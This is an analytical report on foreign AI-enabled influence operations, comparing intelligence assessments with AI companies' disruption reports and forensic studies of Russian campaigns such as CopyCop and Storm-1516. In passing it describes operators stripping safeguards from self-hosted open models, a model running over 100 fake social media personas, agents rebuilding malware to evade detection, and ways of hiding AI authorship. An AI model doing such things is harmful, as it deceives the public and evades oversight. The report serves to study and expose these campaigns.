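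Fifteen days before Metreweli's speech, Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, who leads the armed forces' intelligence organisation of nearly 4,000 specialists, also listed the threats that worried him. In *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, Jones (2026) linked AI with hacking, citing "the exponential rise in AI driven offensive cyber-attacks". He separately mentioned hostile operations short of war that affect Britain almost daily. Jones and Metreweli serve the same government and were speaking about the same adversaries.

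### What US agencies saw in 2024

By early 2024, American officials had begun to say that foreign actors were using AI for influence. Defense One (2026) reports that at the Senate hearing on that year's threat assessment, Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said that Russia was "deploying AI tools in the context of their influence efforts in Ukraine". William Burns, then head of the CIA, said that groups in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire lone attackers. Brett Holmgren, the State Department's intelligence chief, spoke only of what the technology could do, saying that generative AI would lower the barrier for actors with few resources who wanted to interfere in elections.

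The most detailed official account came that September, 45 days before the presidential election, in a one-page update on foreign use of AI from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) reported that generative AI was "helping to improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but that the agencies had not seen it "revolutionize such operations".

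The agencies said Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, and had used it to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris. Iran had used AI to write English and Spanish social media posts and articles for fake news sites, aimed at voters on both left and right. China had used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but the agencies did not find it using AI in any specific operation to affect the election's outcome.

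ODNI also distinguished between making content and spreading it. Russia's AI material varied in how much of it had been released and how far it had spread. The ranking that put Russia first therefore measures output, some of which may have reached almost nobody. The agencies could hardly have learned about unreleased material from social media, which suggests they had other sources, though they described none.

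One of the Russian operations the agencies described needed no AI. Russian operators staged a video in which a woman said Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. They also altered recordings of Harris's speeches. To their credit, the agencies included these examples in a document about AI, as cases where an operator used simpler methods or used AI only to improve real footage.

The phrase the public usually remembers came from an ODNI official who briefed reporters anonymously on the day of the update. The official called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool" and explained that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler" (Michigan Public, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agencies had used "malign influence accelerant" earlier in the year. The phrase does not appear in the written update, but it is a fair summary of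 it. Arson investigators also use "accelerant" for petrol, so readers could imagine a much greater danger than the agencies described.

Unusually, the update set out what would make the risk worse. The danger depended on whether foreign operators could get around the restrictions in AI tools without detection, develop their own advanced models, and target and distribute the content well. According to The Washington Times, an official told reporters that foreign actors were behind in all three.

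Outsiders can use these conditions to update the assessment without access to secret information. The first two have become much weaker barriers since 2024. The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli operators that The New York Times described in September 2026 built their agents on models that anyone can download, so they didn't have to get around a company's safeguards or train their own model. The third has changed less, and people who described those campaigns still called them crude. If the ODNI's reasoning was right, the risk has risen since 2024, and the remaining barrier is the difficulty of reaching an audience.

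The agencies published no sample posts, account names or totals. They said Russia made the most content, but did not say whether that meant hundreds of items or hundreds of thousands, or how confident they were in the ranking.

A month later, 15 days before the vote, the agencies predicted in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) that foreign efforts would intensify and that some of the social media posts were "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced". "Enhanced" is a broad term that can include correcting a post's grammar. The agencies also blamed Russian actors for fabricated claims of illegal activity, citing "newly available intelligence" that they did not disclose.

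### The 2026 assessment leaves elections out

Each year the US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified summary of the threats they consider most important. AlterNet's *'Sidelined' Tulsi Gabbard omits election interference threats and refuses to say why* (2026) quotes Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying that the 2025 edition mentioned foreign interference in elections only "at a high level". The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) did not mention election interference, and The Record reported that this was the first such omission since 2017.

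Warner raised the annual intelligence assessment's omission of foreign election threats at a hearing in March 2026, less than eight months before the midterms. He asked Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, whether she was saying that there was no foreign threat to the elections. She replied that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats", according to The Record. She said that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence showing a potential threat, but that there had been none so far. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) also covered the exchange.

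That answer could mean that the agencies had looked hard and found nothing, or that they had collected little because they had stopped giving the subject much attention. The word "prioritization" suggests the second reading. Either way, the answer seems at odds with the agencies' own account of 2024, when all three countries had been using AI on American political subjects.

The omission had little to do with a loss of interest in AI. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* notes that the 2026 edition was the first to give technology its own section, covering AI, quantum computing and semiconductors, and that the agencies called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space". The agencies now discussed AI mainly as an area in which states compete, and as a way for adversaries to make their other operations more effective.

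Domestic politics is another possible explanation. Defense One reports that over the previous two years the Republican party and the Trump administration had dismantled efforts to prevent the spread of misinformation. Nextgov reported that Gabbard had also been criticized for her part in an FBI raid on an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, a place central to Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. This doesn't prove that anyone removed a finding from the assessment for political reasons, but it does make the assessment's silence weak evidence that the threat had fallen. A sudden run of warnings from a government that wanted new powers would likewise be weak evidence that the threat had risen.

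### Why the wording differs so much

The bodies above were answering different questions at different times, and they showed the public different amounts of evidence.

| Body and date | Claim about AI and influence | How firmly | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, November 2023 | AI will produce fabricated content, ease its spread and improve deepfakes | "Almost certainly" for the first, "likely" for the last | No case of AI disinformation in its release |
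| Parliamentary committee, May 2024 | Deepfakes could mislead people and cause disorder | "Potential" | None reported |
| US agencies, September 2024 | Russia, Iran and China use AI, which speeds up operations without transforming them | Stated as observed | Descriptions by country, without samples or totals |
| MI6, December 2025 | Personalised tools could become a means of control | "Could" | None |
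| US agencies, March 2026 | Foreign election interference not mentioned | None | None |
| MI6, December 2026 | AI will help Russia manipulate people individually, at scale | "We should expect" | A fake transcript with no proven link to AI |

Bodies whose job is to make others prepare usually issue forecasts. The NCSC wants party officials to secure their accounts before an attack, and it loses more by staying quiet about a real danger than by warning of one that never arrives. Beckett was in the same position six weeks before an election. These forecasts tend to describe what could happen, so it would be unfair to treat them as failed predictions when the worst does not occur, and just as mistaken to cite them afterwards as evidence that something happened.

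The US agencies had a different task in 2024. They had promised voters regular reports on what foreign governments were doing during one campaign, and they had collected intelligence on it for months. Even they did not assess the effect on voters. Their finding that AI had not revolutionised influence operations is about how operators work, and it would remain true if a single crude fake had changed thousands of minds.

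Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, reports on threats to the democratic process and counts cases of AI use in elections around the world. The EU's diplomatic service records incidents of foreign information manipulation in annual reports and notes which ones involved AI. Regular counts have an advantage over speeches because they can show trends and can be proven wrong.

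But a tally includes only the cases somebody has noticed, so elections with many journalists and fact-checkers will supply more of them. A rise from one year to the next may mean that investigators have got better at recognising AI. The definition of an incident matters as much as the total, because one fake audio clip and a network of ten thousand automated accounts can each count as a single incident. So can a silly video made by a candidate's supporters, which has little to do with foreign interference.

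Jones told his Cambridge audience a story that illustrates this problem. In the early 1980s, KGB officers in London, including Oleg Gordievsky, who was secretly working for MI6, had orders to count the lights left on in the evening at the Ministry of Defence. Moscow's theory was that more lights meant Britain was more likely to be planning a strike. Jones doubted that this had ever been a good indicator. Even if the officers counted accurately, staff could have been working late for another reason, such as a budget deadline.

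France's VIGINUM takes a narrower approach, investigating particular operations. Its public accusation against BlackCore identified a company, unlike most speeches. An agency that works this way will sound cautious because it speaks only about the operations it has traced, not those it has missed.

Agencies that agree on the facts of a campaign can still describe it very differently, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a Russian contractor uses AI to make two hundred fake videos about a British by-election, posts fifty of them, and attracts ten thousand views, mostly from other fake accounts. The NCSC could say that its forecast of fabricated content had come true. An agency that counts incidents would add one to its total. US analysts could report that Russia had produced more AI content than any other country and that the content's spread varied. An intelligence chief could tell a conference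 that AI was enabling manipulation on a new scale. Each statement would be accurate, or close to it, but a voter who heard all four would still not know that hardly anyone in the constituency had watched the videos.

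## What have AI companies found operators doing with their models?

Officials have rarely shown the public propaganda that a hostile state made with AI, but the companies that run the models have published dozens of cases, often with the posts, the invented names and the operators' own instructions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had reported since February 2024, though these included scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. Most of the influence operations used AI to write or edit text and reached few people. In 2026 some reached many more, mainly by placing articles in real news outlets.

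### How a company catches an operation

When an operator types a request into ChatGPT or Claude, the company that runs the model can see the account, the request and the answer. Operators also reveal things by accident. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted emails for a supposed consultancy in Hong Kong but wrote their requests in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong.

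A single request seldom proves anything, because someone who asks for ten short comments about electricity prices could be a propagandist, a sincere campaigner or a student. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also uses programs called classifiers to check requests and answers for signs of harm, according to its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025).

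Investigators then search the internet for the text the model produced. In one Russian case, OpenAI found that a user had asked for seven tweets in a single request and that six accounts on X had each posted one of them. Tips from other companies also help. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Russian operation aimed at Africa, whose operator had pasted a manager's feedback into ChatGPT.

An AI company can't directly see what operators do with a model's answers after copying them. OpenAI admitted in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. It can look up public posts afterwards, but it can't read private messages, and it has only the view counts that platforms display.

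An AI company also can't see what operators do with a competitor's model or with open-weight models, which are free to download. The operator in the African case asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. Another Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, made videos for YouTube with other companies' tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

What AI companies learn about a campaign can depend on luck. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Without this second request, OpenAI would have known only about the plan. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and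 found it on several platforms, attached to memes that its models had apparently not made. The campaign's YouTube videos had no more than four views each.

### Five operations, then Storm-2035

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations on 30 May 2024, after banning accounts that belonged to five of them. A Russian group, which OpenAI called Bad Grammar, used the company's models to debug code for a Telegram bot and to write short political comments in Russian and English. Doppelganger, another Russian operation, generated comments in five languages and turned news articles into Facebook posts. Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, used the models to research what people were saying on social media, write posts and debug code. The International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian group, generated articles and headlines for its website.

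STOIC, an Israeli company, ran the fifth operation. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that STOIC's website offered monitoring and data analysis to political parties, ministries and municipalities. People working for STOIC used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and websites tied to the operation, which OpenAI nicknamed Zero Zeno. At about the same time, Meta removed hundreds of accounts linked to STOIC and found that some of them posed as Jewish students and African Americans. The New York Times reported a week later that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the campaign, which the ministry denied. Identifying a firm for hire does not establish who hired it, as was also the case with BlackCore in Scotland.

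None of the five scored above 2 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale. Operators sometimes published the model's refusal messages by mistake, and some of the few real people who replied called the posts fake. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public that the operators still had "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". Meta reached a similar view that week, finding that operators' use of AI had not made their networks harder to take down, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

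In August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that Microsoft had named Storm-2035. Its operators used ChatGPT to write long articles for websites that posed as American news outlets, some conservative and some progressive. They also used it to write comments for about a dozen X accounts and one on Instagram, partly by asking the model to reword what real users had posted. The articles and comments covered subjects including the election, Gaza, Israel's presence at the Olympics and, less often, Scottish independence. Most of the posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Two.

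Storm-2035 closely matches what US intelligence agencies said about Iran a month later. It is one of the few cases where the public can compare an official claim about AI with published examples, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' findings.

In January 2025, Google reviewed how state-linked groups were using Gemini. Operators linked to Iran accounted for about three quarters of the influence-related use its analysts could identify. These operators asked for research, translations, invented personas and versions of a message adapted to particular audiences. Google concluded that Gemini was making them more productive without giving them new abilities. It saw little use by Russian operators, but they could have been using other models or hiding their use better.

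### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes a way to compare operations using evidence that outsiders can observe, without knowing what the operators hoped to achieve. An operation gets the highest category, out of six, that the evidence supports.

| Category | What investigators must find |
|---|---|
| One | Activity in one community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
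| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Spread beyond social media into mainstream news outlets |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities, politicians or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call to violence |

OpenAI called the Russian operation in Africa No Bell because one article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The operation's material appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets, which put it in Category One, and also on websites, which raised it to Category Two. One Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers and three newer ones had almost none, so on social media alone the operation would probably have gone no further.

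But real news sites, including that of South Africa's Sunday Independent, published commentary by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators could not find Godsin in Norway's national research database or the university's library, and the author photograph matched a law student's on a Russian networking site. OpenAI put the operation, No Bell, at the low end of Category Four. Publication by real news outlets lifts it to that category. The investigators reported no celebrity or politician repeating the articles, which rules out Category Five, and no policy response or call to violence, which rules out Category Six.

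By contrast, the Russian user who asked for seven tweets belonged to an operation that OpenAI named Fish Food, which supplied posts to the Rybar network. Britain later imposed further sanctions on Rybar. Its main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and one of the tweets had more than 150,000 views. Yet Fish Food scored only at the top end of Category Three, because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick up its material. The scale records the kinds of places an operation has reached, not how many people saw it.

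The least-viewed of the six tweets had 57 views. A single request had produced both that tweet and the one with 150,000 views, so AI's writing can hardly explain the difference in reach. The tweet with 150,000 views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the other came from an account with 827.

*The Breakout Scale* works less well for operations that don't need a large audience, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* explains. The Chinese user who planned the campaign against Takaichi also described a long effort to silence dissidents. Operators had spread a fake obituary of one activist, posed as US immigration officials to warn another and filed thousands of abusive reports to get accounts restricted. Such a campaign succeeds if one person stops posting, even if few others notice. OpenAI gave this effort no score. In an earlier case,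 called "Vague Focus", OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of Category Two but said it had too little evidence to judge the operators' private approaches to people.

### Planted articles and invented institutes

The scores rose in 2026, although not steadily. These are the main influence operations for which OpenAI has described both the use of its models and the spread:

| Reported | Operation | Apparent origin | Main use of the model | Category |
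|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including STOIC's | Russia (two), China, Iran, Israel | Comments, articles, translation, code | Two at most |
| August 2024 | Storm-2035 | Iran | Articles and comments | Low Two |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere | Articles and comments | Low Four |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Commentary articles | Low Four |
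| February 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | Batches of posts | Top Three |
| June 2026 | Two campaigns on US technology policy | China | Comments and cartoons | One and Two |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Promotional posts | Low Three |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Revising articles | Four |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports | Five |

Operators in the Trolling Stone network defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account, and some of the accounts replied to Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music with complaints about Rudnev's treatment. The network's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, comments and shares. Like No Bell, the operation reached Category Four only because news sites, in this case regional ones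 in Argentina, published some of its articles.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills. They were probably employees of a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. A second group criticised US tariffs and asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi Jinping. The operators had plenty of text and pictures on an issue that many Americans care about, but almost no audience.

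The operators behind the International Burke Institute put more effort into looking credible. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked were copies of work published elsewhere. A paper on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT only to write social media posts promoting the site, which typically got few views. Those posts led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

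In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI reported two more operations. In the Iranian one, operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists and used ChatGPT to revise the English. The posting increased after the war between the US and Iran began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, traced one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", to an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper and articles on Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. Daily Kos lets registered users publish their own posts without an editor choosing them, whereas someone at a newspaper normally has to accept a column.

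The other operation was Russian and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" through an invented woman called Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region and hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted.

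Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, described the pair as OpenAI's first high-impact cases, although two of the February operations had already reached the bottom of Category Four. OpenAI gave the Russian operation its highest score, Category Five, even though people did most of the work. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, which is how OpenAI found the operation, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. Antoniuk reports that they did create fake leaked documents with it, but the centre's unwitting staff seem to have produced most of its own publications.

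According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that efforts to place false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those built on fake accounts. The operators claimed in their reports that one story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. A model makes it easier to do what Russian military intelligence did with "Alice Donovan" in 2016, and editors can no longer rely on awkward English as a warning sign. Several operators in 2026 asked for text without em-dashes, or removed them, because readers had begun to treat them as a mark of AI writing.

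### Have models begun to run the accounts?

Some operators have made this change, but the companies have published few examples. The change is also less recent than it seems, since Bad Grammar's operators were already using a model in 2024 to fix the code of a bot, which then did the posting.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 automated social media accounts for paying clients. According to the AI Incident Database, Claude wrote the posts and also decided when and how each account should comment, like or reshare. The service stored the details of its invented people in JSON, a format that software can read, to keep each one consistent across platforms. The clients' messages favoured the interests of countries including the United Arab Emirates, Iran and Kenya. The accounts made moderate political remarks in ordinary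 conversations rather than chasing viral posts, and they interacted with tens of thousands of real users.

Deciding when to like a post matters because timing and variety help make a fake account look human. Paid staff used to handle both, but one employee can run only a few convincing personas a day, while a model can run a hundred. People still chose the clients and the political positions, and Anthropic reported no evidence that any of the real users changed their minds.

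OpenAI's cases have mostly involved less automation than Anthropic's. The Chinese operators who wrote about data centres asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, a request closer to Bad Grammar's two years earlier than to anything in Anthropic's case. The operators in OpenAI's other 2026 cases used ChatGPT mainly to draft, translate or revise text.

Anthropic has also tested how well its models can run an influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a digest of the results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier models but needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. The version with safety training refused both test scenarios from the start. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the result is best read as a minimum for what is possible now.

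Hackers have moved faster than influence operators in handing work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations, in most of which AI carried out or coordinated the attacks directly while people set the targets and reviewed what had been stolen. One Russian espionage group had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. Those agents could tell whether they had succeeded because malware either evades detection or doesn't, whereas an agent running fake voters gets no such clear signal about whether anyone believed it.

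The most automated campaigns publicly known, which used the hundreds of agents that The New York Times described in September 2026, ran on Chinese open-weight models. Operators have a practical reason to choose such models, because nobody can switch off a model that runs on their own machines. An operator who depends on a commercial model can lose every account at once, as the service in Anthropic's case did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports therefore probably understate how far operators have automated their work, and the gap is likely to grow as open models improve.

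### The companies' reasons for publishing

Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. Outsiders cannot tell from these cases what share of propagandists use AI, or whether a rise in cases means more abuse or better detection, and no company can count the operations it missed.

AI companies have a reason to publish because they want to be seen catching abuse, but they also want people to think their products did little harm. OpenAI reported no significant audience increase "due to our services" directly under the headline of its May 2024 announcement. The finding may well be right, and the low view counts support it, but the company had an obvious reason to lead with it. Nimmo also applies the scale he invented to cases involving his employer's product. He published the criteria years before grading those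 cases, so others can at least check his grading.

OpenAI also had a stake in the June 2026 report, because one of the Chinese campaigns opposed the data centres that the company wants to build. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI "is not a neutral party" on this issue, but also that it did not claim foreign propaganda was driving American opposition. The low score OpenAI gave the campaign counts in the company's favour, because describing the campaign as influential would have done more to discredit its opponents.

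Much of the evidence on impact comes from operators' own reports to their superiors, which may be inflated. Some of their figures are more believable because they are embarrassing. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of the published cases. Voice of America reported the fake obituary in 2023, more than two years before OpenAI described the user who said the operation was behind it. After the Burke Institute report, UNICEF denied being one of the institute's partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Outsiders can check posts, websites and invented biographies in this way, but they have to trust the companies' accounts of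 what operators asked the models to do, because the companies publish selected extracts rather than their logs.

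## Which Russian and Chinese campaigns have outside investigators shown using AI?

Researchers outside the AI companies can't see what an operator typed into a model, so they have to infer AI use from what the operator published. Their best evidence comes from operators' mistakes, such as leaving a model's note to its user at the bottom of a news article. Such notes have proved that one Russian campaign, the fake news sites known as CopyCop, used AI. AI also made some of the material in the other campaigns, but investigators know less about how much.

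Research groups name campaigns independently, so one operation can have several names.

| Usual name | Other names | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Often treated as part of Storm-1516 | Runs fake news sites filled with rewritten articles |
| Storm-1516 | Sometimes called CopyCop | Stages videos with false witnesses and plants the stories |
| Doppelganger | Storm-1099 | Clones the websites of real newspapers |
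| Operation Overload | Matryoshka, Storm-1679 | Puts invented claims under the names of real media and experts |
| Pravda network | Portal Kombat | Republishes Russian propaganda in dozens of languages |
| Spamouflage | Dragonbridge, Storm-1376 | Floods social media with posts that favour Beijing |

### DC Weekly before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina revealed that DC Weekly, a website that looked like a small Washington news outlet, belonged to a Russian operation. Its journalists did not exist. Most of its articles came from other outlets, but the operators added more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine, including one that claimed President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), JD Vance,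 then a senator, repeated the yacht story when explaining why he opposed more support for Ukraine.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared a propaganda outlet before and after it adopted AI on 20 September 2023 in *Generative propaganda*. Until then, the site had copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit. Afterwards the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. One article from the first day included a sentence crediting OpenAI's GPT-3 and adding that the views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

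The researchers had downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before anyone exposed it. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day. After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Its output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the effect. A regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump at a known date, also showed a significant increase.

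It is not obvious why AI would have raised output so much, since copying and pasting already took almost no effort. Leaked text suggests that the model not only rewrote articles but also scored possible sources for importance, giving 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority. It therefore probably helped to choose which articles to use. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation could have changed at the same time. For example, hiring another employee that week would have produced much the same data.

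The study also found that the content became more varied. The researchers estimated the share of each article devoted to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures the mixture within each article, so it is weak evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. The change of sources is better evidence. Before AI, the operators needed articles that already had the right slant, but afterwards they could have the model add it to a mainstream report. One leaked note described a "cynical tone" towards the US government and NATO.

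To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

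AI therefore let the operators publish much more at about the same quality. This helped them, though less than the phrase "AI-enhanced propaganda" implies. The survey also gave people an article to read, but the operators' hardest task was getting people to read their articles at all. In early June 2024 the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future found that the AI articles on CopyCop's newer sites had received little or no amplification on social media.

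### CopyCop's three hundred sites

The operators replaced DC Weekly with many similar sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 created that year by September, including 94 aimed at Germany and at least 141 posing as French media. Of 35 new American sites, only six had carried one of the network's invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, apparently to build a history in case the operators needed them.

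By then the operators had stopped relying on OpenAI. Recorded Future concluded that they were running uncensored versions of Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3 on their own servers. The evidence included a login page for self-hosted models on infrastructure connected to the operation, and code that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, showed on French television. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan had complained that there were no very good models "to amplify Russian news" and mentioned using an uncensored Llama.

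Removing a model's safeguards can also make it worse at following instructions. One article on a fake American news site included the model's disclaimer that it could not visit websites and would rely on information up to January 2023. Operators who avoid commercial models escape the companies' monitoring, but in this case they published more mistakes for outsiders to find. This advantage for investigators may not last, because downloadable models have improved a great deal since Llama 3.

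Icard, Vuichard and colleagues published the most detailed forensic work in *Propaganda Forensics* in August 2026. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites and found leaked instructions or other traces of a model on 50 of those sites. One article ended with a ten-point checklist in which the model assessed its own work. According to the checklist, it had condemned Macron, Zelensky and the Ukrainian army, removed references to other media and talked about Putin positively. The original text did not mention the French economy, so the model had added some criticism of it. Another article claimed that Macron's government had worsened an already critical economic situation by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

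About 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the real French press. The propaganda also quoted people about a third as often. These differences fit the checklist, but the checklist comes from a single article. The researchers flagged only 238 articles, about 9% of the collection, and the evidence of AI use in the rest is based on resemblance.

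Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model. They had seven models rewrite the articles, on the principle that a model changes AI-written text less than human writing. The results supported Recorded Future's finding of Llama 3 but also pointed to models from Mistral, a French company. Some of the researchers work for the publisher of Ouest-France, a newspaper the campaign has impersonated. Their collection of propaganda articles is public, so others can check their analysis.

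Recorded Future judges it "very likely" that Dougan runs the sites with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Dougan admitted responsibility for some of the domains in 2024 but denied that they were part of a Russian operation, according to Recorded Future (2024). His denial became less credible in December 2025, when the EU sanctioned him and Russia awarded him a medal, ostensibly for his "fight in the information war", according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026).

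### Storm-1516: real actors with borrowed faces

Storm-1516 produces stories for CopyCop's sites to publish. A typical story begins with a video in which a supposed whistleblower accuses a politician of corruption or sexual abuse. The whistleblower is often an actor whose face has been swapped for someone else's using AI. Anonymous accounts with large followings then spread the claim, some of them probably for money.

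In May 2025 VIGINUM published an analysis of 77 Storm-1516 operations, which ran from August 2023 to 5 March 2025. At least 20 tried to discredit a candidate in a national election or to help parties that suited Moscow, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*. Bloomberg later counted more than 190 invented stories, and found that the group was producing them twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before. Microsoft counted over 1,000 AI-generated videos in the first quarter of 2026. The totals differ partly because VIGINUM counted operations, Bloomberg counted stories and Microsoft counted videos, and a single story can have many videos.

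Some of the stories reach large audiences. In February 2026 the network spread forged emails linking Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found 38,000 posts on X about the claim, with a total of 20.4 million views, and the French foreign ministry's rebuttal account responded. Vance's use of the yacht story would be enough for Category Five on the Breakout Scale. But neither forging emails nor inventing a yacht story requires AI. Recorded Future thought in 2024 that people had probably written the network's targeted stories. AI mostly supplied the disguised faces and the hundreds of ordinary articles around them.

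Much of the spread also depends on a few accounts. An X user called Johnny Midnight, with more than 630,000 followers, published almost 60 of the stories Bloomberg counted, close to a third. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without comment.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a month-old account with few followers posted two videos making a baseless accusation about a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher, identified as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three large accounts reposted one of the videos, which had roughly 857,000 views within a day. Graphika, a firm that studies online communities, judged that the operators had probably made both videos with AI. X suspended the original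 account and one of the large ones by the following evening.

Linvill and other researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516 because they used face-swapping and were spread by the same large accounts as its earlier stories. These habits are good evidence, though a careful imitator could copy them. Investigators are more certain that the operation is Russian than they are about who directs it. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, while the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for directing and paying for deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 US election.

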